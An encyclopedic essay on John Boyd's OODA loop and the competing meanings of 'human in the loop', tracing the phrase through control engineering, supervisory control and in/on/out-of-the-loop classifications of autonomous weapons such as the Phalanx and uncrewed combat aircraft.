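# The OODA loop as a framework for human control of machines

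## Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle

The OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop is a model of how people and organisations act in conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a United States Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who helped to design aircraft and spent his retirement lecturing on strategy, developed it. In outline, someone in a fight takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out, then takes in the result and starts again. Western armed forces teach the model, and business consultants and sports coaches have adopted it.

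Writers on autonomous weapons and AI systems also use Boyd's four stages to mark where a person enters a machine's cycle from sensing to acting, and they often take "the loop" in "human in the loop" to be Boyd's. Two rather different models go by Boyd's name, and how well the model serves this purpose depends a good deal on which one a writer means.

### From the cockpit to the sketch

Boyd published almost nothing. He gave more than 1,500 briefings and kept changing the slides, so historians have to work from recordings, successive versions and notes in margins. This is one reason accounts of the loop's origin differ.

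The usual account of the loop's origin begins in the Korean War. American pilots in the F-86 Sabre shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, according to Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), although the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd, who flew in Korea briefly at the end of the war, later attributed the American success to good training, a cockpit with a clearer view, and an aircraft that could switch quickly between manoeuvres. It is easy to read the loop back into this explanation, since the pilot who sees and changes course sooner completes the cycle first. Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* presents the Korean kill ratio as the puzzle that led Boyd to the idea.

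Boyd himself said otherwise. In the early 1980s the military historian Roger Spiller wrote a critique of his work, and Boyd scribbled a correction in the margin: no, the loop came from "work and anomalies" in the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, reproduce the note. The two aircraft were prototypes, built by General Dynamics and Northrop, that competed in the early 1970s. (One chapter of the same book calls the Northrop aircraft the YF-18, apparently by confusion with the F/A-18 Hornet, the naval fighter that grew out of it.)

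Boyd had helped develop energy-maneuverability theory, a method of comparing fighters by how well each can gain or shed energy at a given speed, height and tightness of turn. According to its charts, the YF-16 and YF-17 should have been closely matched, and the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Boyd and Manoeuvre Warfare* even rates the YF-17 slightly better on paper. In the air, however, the YF-16 was plainly better. Boyd concluded that the charts had left out the YF-16's ability to switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. He called such a change a "fast transient".

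In a mid-1970s briefing, Boyd drew a general lesson from two prototype aircraft. A pilot should work at a faster tempo than the adversary, or inside the adversary's time scale, because the adversary will then find the pilot's behaviour ambiguous and become confused. A few slides later, Boyd applied the lesson to war as a whole. This was a large generalisation from two prototypes, and his critics have objected to it ever since.

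Boyd then spent about a decade developing the idea with examples from military history in a briefing called "Patterns of Conflict", but he left the loop undefined. According to *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* by Chet Richards, a strategy writer who worked with him, the phrase "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five of the 319 slides Boyd made before 1995, with no definition on any of the five. Nearly everywhere else, it follows the word "inside". Early in 1995, Boyd mailed Richards a pencil drawing to turn into a computer graphic, and the two discussed which arrows should be solid and where they should point. The result was Boyd's *The Essence of Winning & Losing* (1995), a set of five slides that he finished revising in January 1996, little more than a year before he died. The fourth slide contains the only diagram of the loop he ever presented.

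### The four stages

A cyclist riding past a row of parked cars sees a head move behind one of the windows (observation). She takes it to mean that the driver is about to get out and may open a door into her path. This is orientation, in which a person uses what she already knows to interpret what she has observed. She chooses to move out towards the middle of the lane (decision) and steers (action). She then has new things to observe, such as whether the door opens and the horn of a van behind her, and the cycle repeats.

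Boyd also labelled the decision stage "hypothesis" and the action stage "test". As Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* points out, these labels mean that Boyd did not assume people have understood their situation by the time they act. Sometimes they act in order to find out. A cyclist who guesses that a car door is about to open, for example, might ring her bell to see whether the driver looks round, and what happens next tells her something about her guess.

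### What the full diagram adds

So far this could be a plain circle. The 1995–96 diagram is more crowded, and most of the crowding is in the orientation box. Air University’s *Boyd’s OODA Loop*, a corrected print of the diagram, has five items there, and Boyd joined each of them to all the others:

- **Genetic heritage:** the body and senses a person was born with. The cyclist's eyesight and speed of reaction belong here.
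- **Cultural traditions:** habits of mind picked up from a society or an organisation. A British cyclist in Paris expects traffic from the wrong side.
- **Previous experiences:** perhaps a car door has hit her before.
- **New information:** she is on a hired bicycle and has just found out that the brakes are weak.
- **Analyses and synthesis:** taking apart what one knows and putting the pieces together differently. Boyd's favourite illustration was the snowmobile, which somebody made by combining parts of earlier inventions.

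The other additions are arrows. Outside information and unfolding circumstances flow into observation, and from there several kinds of path connect the stages.

| Path | Where it runs | In the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Observation to orientation to decision to action | She sees the head move, reads it as a warning, chooses to move out, and steers |
| Feedback | From decision, and from action, back to observation | Having chosen to move out, she checks over her shoulder; having steered, she sees how much room she has |
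| Interaction with the environment | From action into the world, and back to observation | The van driver brakes because she moved |
| Implicit guidance and control | From orientation back to observation | She was already looking through car windows, because she knows about doors |
| Implicit guidance and control | From orientation straight to action | She drifts outwards with no moment of choosing |

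The two paths of implicit guidance and control most distinguish this diagram from a circle. Beneath it, Boyd asked the viewer to note how "orientation shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action", and how what comes in through observation shapes orientation in turn. Orientation, though drawn as the second of four steps, therefore affects what a person notices and can set off an action without passing through the decision step.

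Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, thinks that most actions in a fight should take this shortcut from orientation to action, skipping the explicit decision step. A skilled person or a well-practised team has a repertoire of actions it can start at once, and stopping to choose among them explicitly would take time and give the opponent a chance to interrupt. In his account, the person still selects one action from among many, but does so within orientation, using a mental model to predict what each action would do. He distinguishes this from a true reflex, a direct link from observation to action, which Boyd left out of the framework.

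In an organisation, the shortcut works only if members see things in much the same way. Richards gives the example of a nuclear submarine whose captain, David Marquet, reported completing operational missions while giving almost no explicit orders. Marquet wrote that instead of one captain directing 134 men, the boat had 135 people working out what it needed to do. Boyd thought that people developed this shared outlook by repeatedly facing varied situations together, and that superiors could not safely give subordinates much freedom without it.

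Richards writes that however well people understand each other, they cannot rely on the shortcut when nuclear weapons are involved, when they handle money, or when they must document that they have complied with a rule. In those cases an organisation wants an explicit decision that somebody can point to afterwards. He makes little of this exception, but it is important for any question about control, because a cycle that is excellent for winning a fight may leave no identifiable moment at which anyone chose.

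Orientation can also distort observation, because people look for what they expect to see. What they find confirms the expectation, so they look for more of the same. Strategists who follow Boyd call this "incestuous amplification". Richards considers it almost impossible to cure from inside an organisation, since all the data its members gather seem to support the accepted view.

### Getting inside an opponent's loop

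Boyd never properly defined the phrase he used most, getting inside an adversary's loop. He came closest on a slide in "Patterns of Conflict", which describes it as observing, orienting, deciding and acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". The phrase evokes a fighter pilot turning inside an opponent's turn. Richards also explains it as changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend it.

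If one side moves again before its opponent has worked out what the first move means, the opponent's response will suit a situation that no longer exists. The response will have results he did not expect, and he must make sense of those as well as the new move. With each pass, his picture of events drifts further from the facts. In Brown and Osinga's view, an initial advantage is basically enough as long as the opponent cannot compensate for it, because feedback magnifies a late or mistaken response. Boyd hoped this would leave the opponent's forces in confusion and panic, with units that still existed but no longer acted together.

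Speed helps a side get inside its opponent's loop, but Richards insists that being faster is not the same thing, and he has good examples in which the slower side is inside the faster side's loop. A deceiver wants the victim to decide quickly, while the false impression is fresh. A martial artist stands still while an attacker flails, then strikes once.

His business example is the contest between Honda and Yamaha for the Japanese motorcycle market, in which Honda released 113 new models in 18 months and Yamaha released 37. Richards argues that the number of models mattered less than what Honda learned from them about what customers wanted and how to influence their preferences.

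Still, Boyd was less consistent about speed than Richards makes him. Richards writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for going through the loop faster. Yet the last slide of the mid-1970s briefing reads "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", and Richards himself quotes a later slide on which a faster tempo leaves the adversary disoriented and unable to keep up. Brown and Osinga concede that Boyd often suggested one could win by cycling faster. People who came away from his briefings with a theory of speed had kept one part of what he told them and dropped the rest.

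### Two versions

The part they kept became the simple version of the OODA loop, a circle of four steps in which each step starts when the previous one ends and whoever finishes first wins. Boyd never put this circle on a slide, although Richards grants that he used to describe the loop informally in much the same way. The simple version spread anyway. *Joint Vision 2010*, a planning document from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised forces that could observe, orient, decide and act "much more quickly than our opponents". *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes a footnote from the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, in which the enemy's reactions grow slower and slower by comparison until events overcome him. In this version of the loop, a machine that completes the circle faster than a person can looks like a clear improvement.

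The other version is the sketch of 1995–96, in which orientation dominates, the stages run at the same time, and much action happens without an explicit decision. In *Boyd’s OODA “Loop”*, a blog post on the sketch, Richards writes that the loop requires people to make implicit and explicit decisions and link them to actions while they keep experimenting and learning, but he denies that it is a model of how they make those decisions.

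Richards does find a place for the circle inside the sketch. People add to their repertoire by observing, analysing, forming a hypothesis and testing it, and that process is a loop. They use the repertoire mostly by going directly from orientation to action. In a real contest they do both at once, so he objects to teaching the circle as a simplified version of the whole sketch.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *OODA versus ASDA* takes the opposite view and defends the simple loop as a metaphor that anyone can understand, but that should not be treated as an accurate account of warfare or command. That defence seems fair for classroom use, but it is less reassuring when a planning document proposes to win wars by completing the loop before the enemy does.

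### Storr's objection and Richards's reply

Jim Storr, a British Army officer, made the sharpest attack on the circular model in the *RUSI Journal* in 2001. He began by noting that a division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, apparently takes 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one. If the OODA loop were a sequence, a division would need at least 36 hours to complete it. Divisions reacted far faster than that in the 1991 Gulf War and other recent operations.

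Storr argued that armies do not wait until they have acted before they observe again. They observe, orient and act continuously, and commanders occasionally make decisions as a result. "There is no OODA loop," he concluded, and he called the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

In his reply, Richards agrees with most of this. He writes that a simple sequential loop is a bad model of how organisations behave in conflict, and that it is just as well Boyd never included one in his work. In Boyd's final diagram, observation continues during action, and orientation can trigger an action whenever the moment seems right. Storr's description of three continuous processes and an occasional decision fits this diagram fairly well.

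Brown and Osinga add that Boyd thought each level of command had its own loop, rather than one loop for the whole army. In "Patterns of Conflict", small units have short cycles that run inside the longer cycles of the headquarters above them. A company can still react in minutes when its division works on a 36-hour cycle.

I think Richards answers the charge that real decision-making is not a sequence, at least as a reading of Boyd. The reply is a weaker defense of "getting inside" the loop. Richards holds that anyone who produces the right effects in an opponent, such as confusion and paralysis, is operating inside the loop "regardless of how you draw" it. But if those effects define the phrase, it can't explain them. By that definition, someone was inside the enemy's loop if and only if the enemy collapsed, so it is hard to see what battle could count against the idea.

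Storr also objected that it is "tenuous" to generalise from aircraft design to the command of large formations, and redrawing the loop cannot answer this objection. Boyd's defenders point to his extensive reading in military history and the sciences. Brown and Osinga do so at length, but they also admit that he used history selectively, to illustrate patterns he had already seen in air combat. Such illustrations can make a model plausible, but they do not test it.

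Psychologists have raised a different objection. *Rethinking OODA* (2009) argues that the loop no longer matches modern theories of cognition and proposes a replacement built around goal-oriented mental models. This is a reasonable criticism of the circle, but the sketch already has mental models at its centre, under the name of orientation.

Both versions of the loop are about people. Richards notes that in Boyd's scheme only individuals have orientations, and an organisation has at best an outlook that its members share. Boyd came closest to discussing machines in "Organic Design for Command and Control", a briefing he first drafted in 1982. It opens with recent American failures of command, including the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. Boyd complained that the official response was to ask for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into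 one giant system. He wanted commanders to depend on trust and shared experience instead, but he offered no theory of how people should control machines.

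## What "the loop" refers to

Engineers had a theory of how people control machines, and they were already calling part of it a loop a decade before Boyd's first briefings. Their loop differs from his, and office workers mean something else when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop. A general or a software company that promises a "human in the loop" may mean any of these, and the value of the promise depends on which one they mean.

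### Control, information and decision

A thermostat set to 20°C measures the temperature of a room. If the reading is 18°C, the thermostat switches the heating on, then switches it off when the reading reaches 20°C. This is a control loop, in which a device compares a sensor reading with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. It is a loop because each correction changes the next reading. Disconnecting the sensor would break the loop, even though the heater and the goal would remain.

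A pilot who holds a compass heading by hand corrects errors as a thermostat does. She sees that the aircraft has drifted five degrees to the left, banks gently to the right, and levels the wings as the compass comes round. The signal travels from the aircraft to the compass, through the pilot, and back to the aircraft, which is what engineers mean by a human in the loop. The term refers only to the signal's path, so it applies even if an air traffic controller chose the heading.

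Someone who wants to be "kept in the loop" is asking for news. In *Humanwashing*, a paper on the language of human oversight, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that the phrase implies the person will not normally have to act. Information is passed around a group, and nobody expects it to return to its source. Researchers on automation also use this sense. Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance as mainly meaning that operators had lost track of what was happening. A pilot who watches the autopilot hold a heading is therefore out of the control loop but still in the information loop, as long as she pays attention.

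A decision cycle is one pass from sensing a situation to acting on it. An example is the cyclist's response to seeing a head move in a parked car. A thermostat is given a goal and never revises it, but the cyclist has to work out what is happening and may change her goal, for example by deciding to get off and walk. Her cycle may also run only once, and it may end in something that later correction can't undo.

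Boyd's cycle returns to its start by so many routes that the Swedish researcher Berndt Brehmer, cited in Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, denied that it was truly a loop.

### The phrase before Boyd

In a February 1965 report for NASA, *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, Pedelty sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and closed-loop systems that had no human in them and followed fairly constant commands.

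Pedelty described the progress of automation as three steps that engineers repeat. They get a system working with a human in the loop, find out what the human does to control it, and build machinery to do the same. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, they can remove the human. Otherwise the human stays, with less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which held an aircraft's roll, pitch and heading steady and could perhaps follow a radio beam. The pilot could then concentrate on planning and navigation, but still had to look out for other aircraft, severe weather and obstructions.

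Pedelty's pilot remains in the loop to do work that nobody has built a machine to do, not to give permission. One obstacle to building such a machine is the difficulty of getting an exact description of what pilots do. A separate chapter, on gathering and analysing data, covers systems in which a person makes the final decision, which Pedelty called "man-machine systems". At least in this report, Pedelty treated being in the loop and making the final decision as different subjects.

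Pedelty was writing before the flight tests that gave Boyd his idea, and the usage was not unusual. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), the American engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the history of his field into fifteen-year phases. In the second, from about 1955 to 1970, he writes, engineers modelled the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control "containing the human operator".

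### Supervisory control

Computers made it possible for a person to hand over the control loop while still directing the task. People wanted this partly because distance delays feedback. If an operator on Earth steers a robot arm on the Moon by hand, she sees the result of each movement of the stick two and a half seconds later. She sees the arm short of a rock and pushes the stick. The picture does not change, so she pushes further. When the picture catches up, the arm has gone past the rock, and her correction then carries it too far the other way. The loop becomes unstable because each correction is based on an out-of-date picture.

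Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* reports that laboratory experiments had revealed the problem of delay in remote control by 1965, and that the lunar lander Surveyor demonstrated it vividly on a real mission. An operator can cope by making a small move and waiting to see what happens, but this is slow. In 1967, Sheridan and his colleague Ferrell proposed an alternative, which engineers call supervisory control. The operator sends goals, plans and constraints instead of movements, and receives reports of progress and difficulties. A computer beside the remote arm does the sensing and correcting. Sheridan adds that this helps even without a delay, because an arm about to drop something may have to react faster than a distant person can.

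The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes Sheridan's strictest definition, in which people intermittently program a computer "that itself closes an autonomous control loop" and continually receive information from it. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* (roughly, "What is supervisory control?"), divides the machine's work between two computers. One interprets the person's instructions and presents information in a form the person can understand. The other is near the equipment and runs the feedback control.

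A person who sets a thermostat and occasionally checks whether the room feels right is a supervisor of this kind. She is outside the loop that holds the temperature but inside a slower one, in which she feels the room's temperature and adjusts the dial. Whether she counts as "in the loop" depends on which loop the speaker means.

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process includes steering, or deciding to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only managing speed and distance, the driver only watches over it.

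### Is it Boyd's loop?

In *Understanding "the Loop"*, a law journal article about drones, Marra and McNeil (2013) write that when commentators debate whether drone warfare leaves humans in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about".

Marra and McNeil had a practical reason for wanting "the loop" to mean the OODA loop. Lawmakers were about to regulate machines that people called "autonomous" without agreeing on what the word meant, and the two feared that people would misunderstand one another. In their view, the OODA loop gave engineers, soldiers and the public a common language. The armed forces already taught it. For engineers, Marra and McNeil pointed to Sheridan's model, which divides the handling of information into four stages, from acquiring it to carrying out an action, and which they said "tracks" Boyd's.

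Marra and McNeil also thought the loop made machines easier to compare. In their example, a man called Dave and a robot called Hal each meet a boulder in the road. Dave can walk round it almost without thinking. Hal might detect the boulder but have to stop while it processes the data, or its program might only allow it to halt and call an operator. Going through the stages in order shows where a machine depends on a person, and Marra and McNeil base their proposals for regulating drones on such comparisons.

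They admit that the four stages overlap in time and are a considerable simplification. They print Boyd's full diagram, with its feedback, but Dave and Hal use the simple circular version.

The best evidence for reading "the loop" as Boyd's OODA loop comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 forecast for unmanned aircraft. The *Flight Plan* opens one paragraph with the effect of faster computing on the OODA loop and predicts that by 2047 technology could cut the time to complete it to micro- or nanoseconds. Two sentences later, plainly still referring to Boyd's loop, it predicts that humans will increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop".

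But Marra and McNeil's footnote citing the Air Force also cites *Out of the Loop*, in which the journalist Harris discusses the same forecast. Harris takes "in the loop" to mean that people still fly the aircraft, which is the engineers' sense of the phrase, as with the pilot watching her compass.

Brandon Baker, an Air Force colonel, used the phrase in much the same way in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop", so that one pilot could be in charge of a fleet of small drones, but he said that a human would still decide on airstrikes. These statements would contradict each other if there were a single OODA loop that ended in an airstrike, but they are consistent if he was talking about who steers the drones.

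Marra and McNeil could reply that flying and striking are separate OODA loops, and that Baker meant only the first. This would save the claim, but if keeping an aircraft level counts as an OODA loop, so does keeping a room at 20°C, and calling the loop Boyd's no longer identifies which loop is meant.

The similarity between Sheridan's stages and Boyd's also doesn't show that engineers who said "loop" had Boyd in mind. Pedelty could not have, because Boyd had not yet described the OODA loop in 1965, when Pedelty was writing.

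American officials also use "the loop" in different senses, and some of them don't mean Boyd's loop. DiNapoli collects several examples. A colonel in the Pentagon's office for countering drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", a remark about what the rules allow. Air Force officials praised an exercise for putting warfighters "in the loop early", at the point "where concepts meet code", which sounds like soldiers helping to develop software.

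Marra and McNeil's claim is therefore wrong as history, and it describes current usage among some military planners but not others. It works better as a recommendation, because a writer who uses Boyd's stages has to say which part of the work a person does, and the phrase "human in the loop" lets a writer leave that out.

### Loops with no way back

Wilson and colleagues make the more basic complaint that most decision systems now in use contain no loop at all. They accept that a remotely operated robot has one, because information comes in from its sensors and instructions go back out to its motors. A decision system takes in information from many places, but its decision does not routinely go back to them.

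A bank's lending software, for instance, might read an applicant's salary, debts and payment history and recommend a refusal. An employee approves the recommendation, and the applicant gets a letter. This process runs in a straight line, with the employee at one step, so calling her a "human in the loop" wrongly suggests continual correction.

Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it may not have. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without describing what the human does. It can also have legal value, because some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on decision tasks than the better of the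 two did alone.

One defense of the phrase is that the return path runs through the world, as one does in Boyd's full diagram. A drone that fires a missile can film the result, and an AI agent that edits a file can read it again before its next step. The bank also learns which of its borrowers failed to repay, though this may take years. But it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, so it can detect only one of its two kinds of error.

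The defender can also point to systems that improve through human feedback, which Wilson and colleagues concede involve a genuine loop. They argue, however, that such interactive systems are nowhere near use in consequential settings, and that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. The second argument is stronger, because a bank could retrain its software every month on its employees' corrections without helping an applicant it wrongly refused today.

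Perhaps the best defence is to drop the idea of a literal loop. An employee who can refuse to sign has power over a loan even if no information comes back to her, just as a judge who can refuse a warrant has power over a search. This seems right. Wilson and colleagues' point about the missing return path shows that the engineering meaning does not apply, so nobody should expect the employee to correct errors as a thermostat corrects a cold room, but it does not show that her signature is worthless. Judging its worth would require knowing what she sees and how often she refuses, and Wilson and colleagues themselves propose surveys of how often people override such systems.

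### Swapping one meaning for another

When a pilot flies an armed drone over a satellite link, the engineering problem with having a human in the control loop is delay. If the pilot's corrections arrive late, the aircraft may wander or oscillate, and an onboard autopilot will hold it steadier. Taking the human out of this loop improves control of the aircraft and need not change who decides to fire.

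"Humans are too slow to be in the loop" can mean that people react too slowly to steady a drone in gusty wind, or that they are too slow to decide whether to fire. People can easily mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second, but someone who is too slow to steady the drone may still have time to judge a target they have been watching for an hour. A delay before firing can also be useful, because it gives someone time to look again and refuse.

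Keeping people informed is easier than giving them the authority to intervene. An air force could send a drone's video to twenty analysts and truthfully say that all of them were in the loop, even if none could stop a strike. If the public takes "in the loop" to mean having authority, it will wrongly believe that any of the twenty could stop one.

The opposite confusion is also possible. A commander who approves a missile launch has the authority to decide and may have all the available information. But if the missile accepts no further commands and a bus then turns into the target's street, the commander can see the bus on the screen but has no control loop through which to intervene.

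## In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually sort autonomous weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. DiNapoli takes the definitions of these phrases from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report called for a ban on weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention, and it presented the three categories as already in common use.

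The 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* defines in-the-loop weapons as robots "that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons choose and attack targets by themselves while a human operator supervises them and "can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons are "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction".

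The US Department of Defense defines its own terms in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive it first issued in the same month as the report. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is operator-supervised if its design also lets operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

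Suppose a radar-controlled gun guards a harbour, and the only guard on duty faints at the console as a boat comes in. If the guard is in the loop, the gun may find the boat and mark it as a threat, but it doesn't fire without the guard's command. If the guard is on the loop, the gun fires because nobody has stopped it. If the guard is out of the loop, the gun acts as it would have with the guard awake.

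| Category | Closest US term | Where a person can affect the machine's cycle | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The machine may observe and orient by itself, and may propose a target. It must wait for a person at the decision stage. | It does not fire |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The machine goes through all four stages by itself. A person can stop it along the way, and the last chance usually comes just before or during the action. | It fires |
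| Out of the loop | Autonomous, with no supervision | The machine goes through all four stages. It never waits, and nobody can stop it. | It fires, as it would have anyway |

The two sets of terms do not match exactly. Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) that the American term "autonomous" covers supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones. An American official who mentions an autonomous weapon may therefore mean one that a human operator can switch off.

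"Semi-autonomous" is also broader than it sounds. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track targets and choose the moment to fire, as long as an operator selected the target. The category includes some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the target they chose. Even then, an anti-ship missile may hit a ship that nobody selected if one sails into the search area.

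Others define the phrases differently. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, defines "in the loop" as requiring human input at every stage. The harbour guard, whose only task is to approve the shot, would be in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition but not under the card's. The card also lists people who are over, beside and after the loop.

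In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told senators that the armed forces had to move from a "human in the loop" to a "human on the loop". But DiNapoli quotes him as adding that the new arrangement would identify the key areas where humans had to make the decisions. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, a machine that must wait for those decisions has a human in the loop.

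### The Phalanx

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, is a warship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for approaching objects, works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, fires at those that do, and checks whether it has destroyed them. Sailors choose when to put it in this mode and can order it to hold fire. In another mode, it finds and tracks the target but fires only if a sailor gives permission.

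In automatic mode, the Phalanx has a human on the loop, and in American terms it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the supervisor has little time to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time, a sailor would have to notice that the gun had picked a target, realise that it was the wrong one, and stop the gun.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it has a human on the loop but the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. By that standard, the Phalanx may be out of the loop for any single burst of fire, because the crew has very little control over whether it fires in the next three seconds. But they have a good deal of control over whether the gun is active on a given afternoon. If a friendly helicopter is due, they can take the gun out of automatic mode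 half an hour before it arrives.

A still faster cycle runs within each burst. The radar tracks both the missile and the gun's own shells, and the gun corrects its aim by the distance between them. This is a control loop like a thermostat's, and it runs too fast for any sailor to take part.

The US Army uses a land version, C-RAM, against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. DiNapoli writes that an operator certifies the target before C-RAM fires, which should put a human in the loop. But the operator has little time, and a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes said that this "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". So the C-RAM operator, though nominally in the loop, may exercise hardly more judgement over a shot than the sailor on the loop.

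### Where to draw the loop

Pentagon policy has no general rule that a human must always be in the loop, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) and Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who writes on military ethics, both point out. Chapa has heard many officials assure audiences that it does, and he complains in the magazine *Providence* that they seldom say which loop they mean.

His example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The human is out of the loop if the loop covers only how the missile sets its course, but in it if the loop also includes the pilot's decision to launch at that aircraft.

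This is a good objection to the bare phrase, but it is weaker against the formal definitions. Human Rights Watch's and the Department of Defense's definitions both concern selecting and attacking targets, and a missile that calculates a course towards the aircraft its pilot chose has not selected a target. Under either definition, the AMRAAM in Chapa's example is under human control. However, the boundary is only as clear as the meaning of "select", which becomes harder to define as machines take on more of the work.

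A driver using adaptive cruise control is in or on the loop depending on whether the loop includes steering. If the manufacturer automates the steering, the driver's place in that larger loop changes, although the brakes work as they did before. DiNapoli asks which system investigators should examine after a crash.

It is even harder to say whether a human is in, on or out of the loop with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2022, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays". In American football, a coach calls a play from the sideline, and the players carry it out and adapt to what the other team does.

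Kendall's pilot gives a command, which suggests a human in the loop. DiNapoli doubts this, because few people would say that a coach takes part in a play by calling it. He is tempted to place the pilot on the loop instead. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli then supposes that the uncrewed jet, without a command from the pilot to do so, briefly leaves its task to deal with a threat to the pilot's aircraft.

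These disagreements arise because short cycles run inside longer ones, as they do in Boyd's description of an army. An aircraft adjusts its control surfaces many times a second, takes minutes to attack a target, and flies a mission that may last hours. Marra and McNeil acknowledged in an earlier version of their argument, which DiNapoli cites, that a machine may go through the loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission. People usually take part in the longer cycles but not the shortest.

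Whoever decides where the loop begins and ends can also decide whether a human counts as in it. James Baker's *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) argues that with AI a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human wrote the initial code and chose to deploy the machine. By that reasoning, a landmine has a human in the loop, because people designed and buried it. If the loop is drawn narrowly enough, though, the human is out of the loop once a rifle bullet leaves the barrel.

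Baker is right that the people who design and deploy a machine influence what it does, but knowing this doesn't help someone find out whether a person will check the target before a strike. The choice of boundary can also serve a speaker's interests. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article about the planned update to the directive, warns that defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

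### Naming the action, the time span and the person

A clearer description replaces "the loop" with three details: what the machine might do, when a person could affect that action, and who that person is. For example, "there is a human in the loop" might become "the jet cannot attack a radar until the pilot has named that radar".

Suppose a pilot orders an uncrewed jet to destroy a particular radar on a ridge. The jet flies there by itself, reporting its position. Near the ridge, the enemy jams the radio link, but the jet's makers have designed it to complete the attack without the link. The makers have also allowed it to shoot at any aircraft that threatens the pilot.

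| Action | Time span | Person | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking this radar rather than another target | Until the pilot gives the order | The pilot | In the loop: the jet must wait for the order |
| Following its chosen route | From the order until the jamming starts | The pilot | On the loop: the pilot can redirect the jet or call it back |
| Releasing the weapon at the radar | After the jamming starts | Nobody | Out of the loop: no one can stop the release |
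| Shooting at an aircraft that threatens the pilot | After the jamming starts | Nobody | Out of the loop: no one approves the target or can stop the attack |

Kendall's metaphor and Rasmussen's objection both fit this mission, because they describe different rows. The last two rows differ in that the pilot selected the radar, even if the release came later and nobody could prevent it, whereas nobody selected the threatening aircraft. The bottom row is the most relevant to someone who worries about machines choosing whom to kill, but asking whether the mission had a human in the loop would never reveal it.

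Even with this remedy, a company could be evasive by truthfully reporting that a person approves every take-off and leaving out the attacks. But it would at least have to say "take-off", and a listener could then ask who approves the targets.

Chapa's deeper objection in Providence is that people who talk about the machine's loop start with the machine's job and then look for somewhere to put the human. He would rather define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help. Naming the action partly meets this objection, because the action can be one that matters to people, such as deciding that a building is a military target, even if it isn't a step in the software. Somebody still has to decide which actions matter.

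### Changing category during a mission

The description must also include the time span, because a weapon can change category in flight. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* notes that human involvement can change during an operation, which makes a fixed classification less useful.

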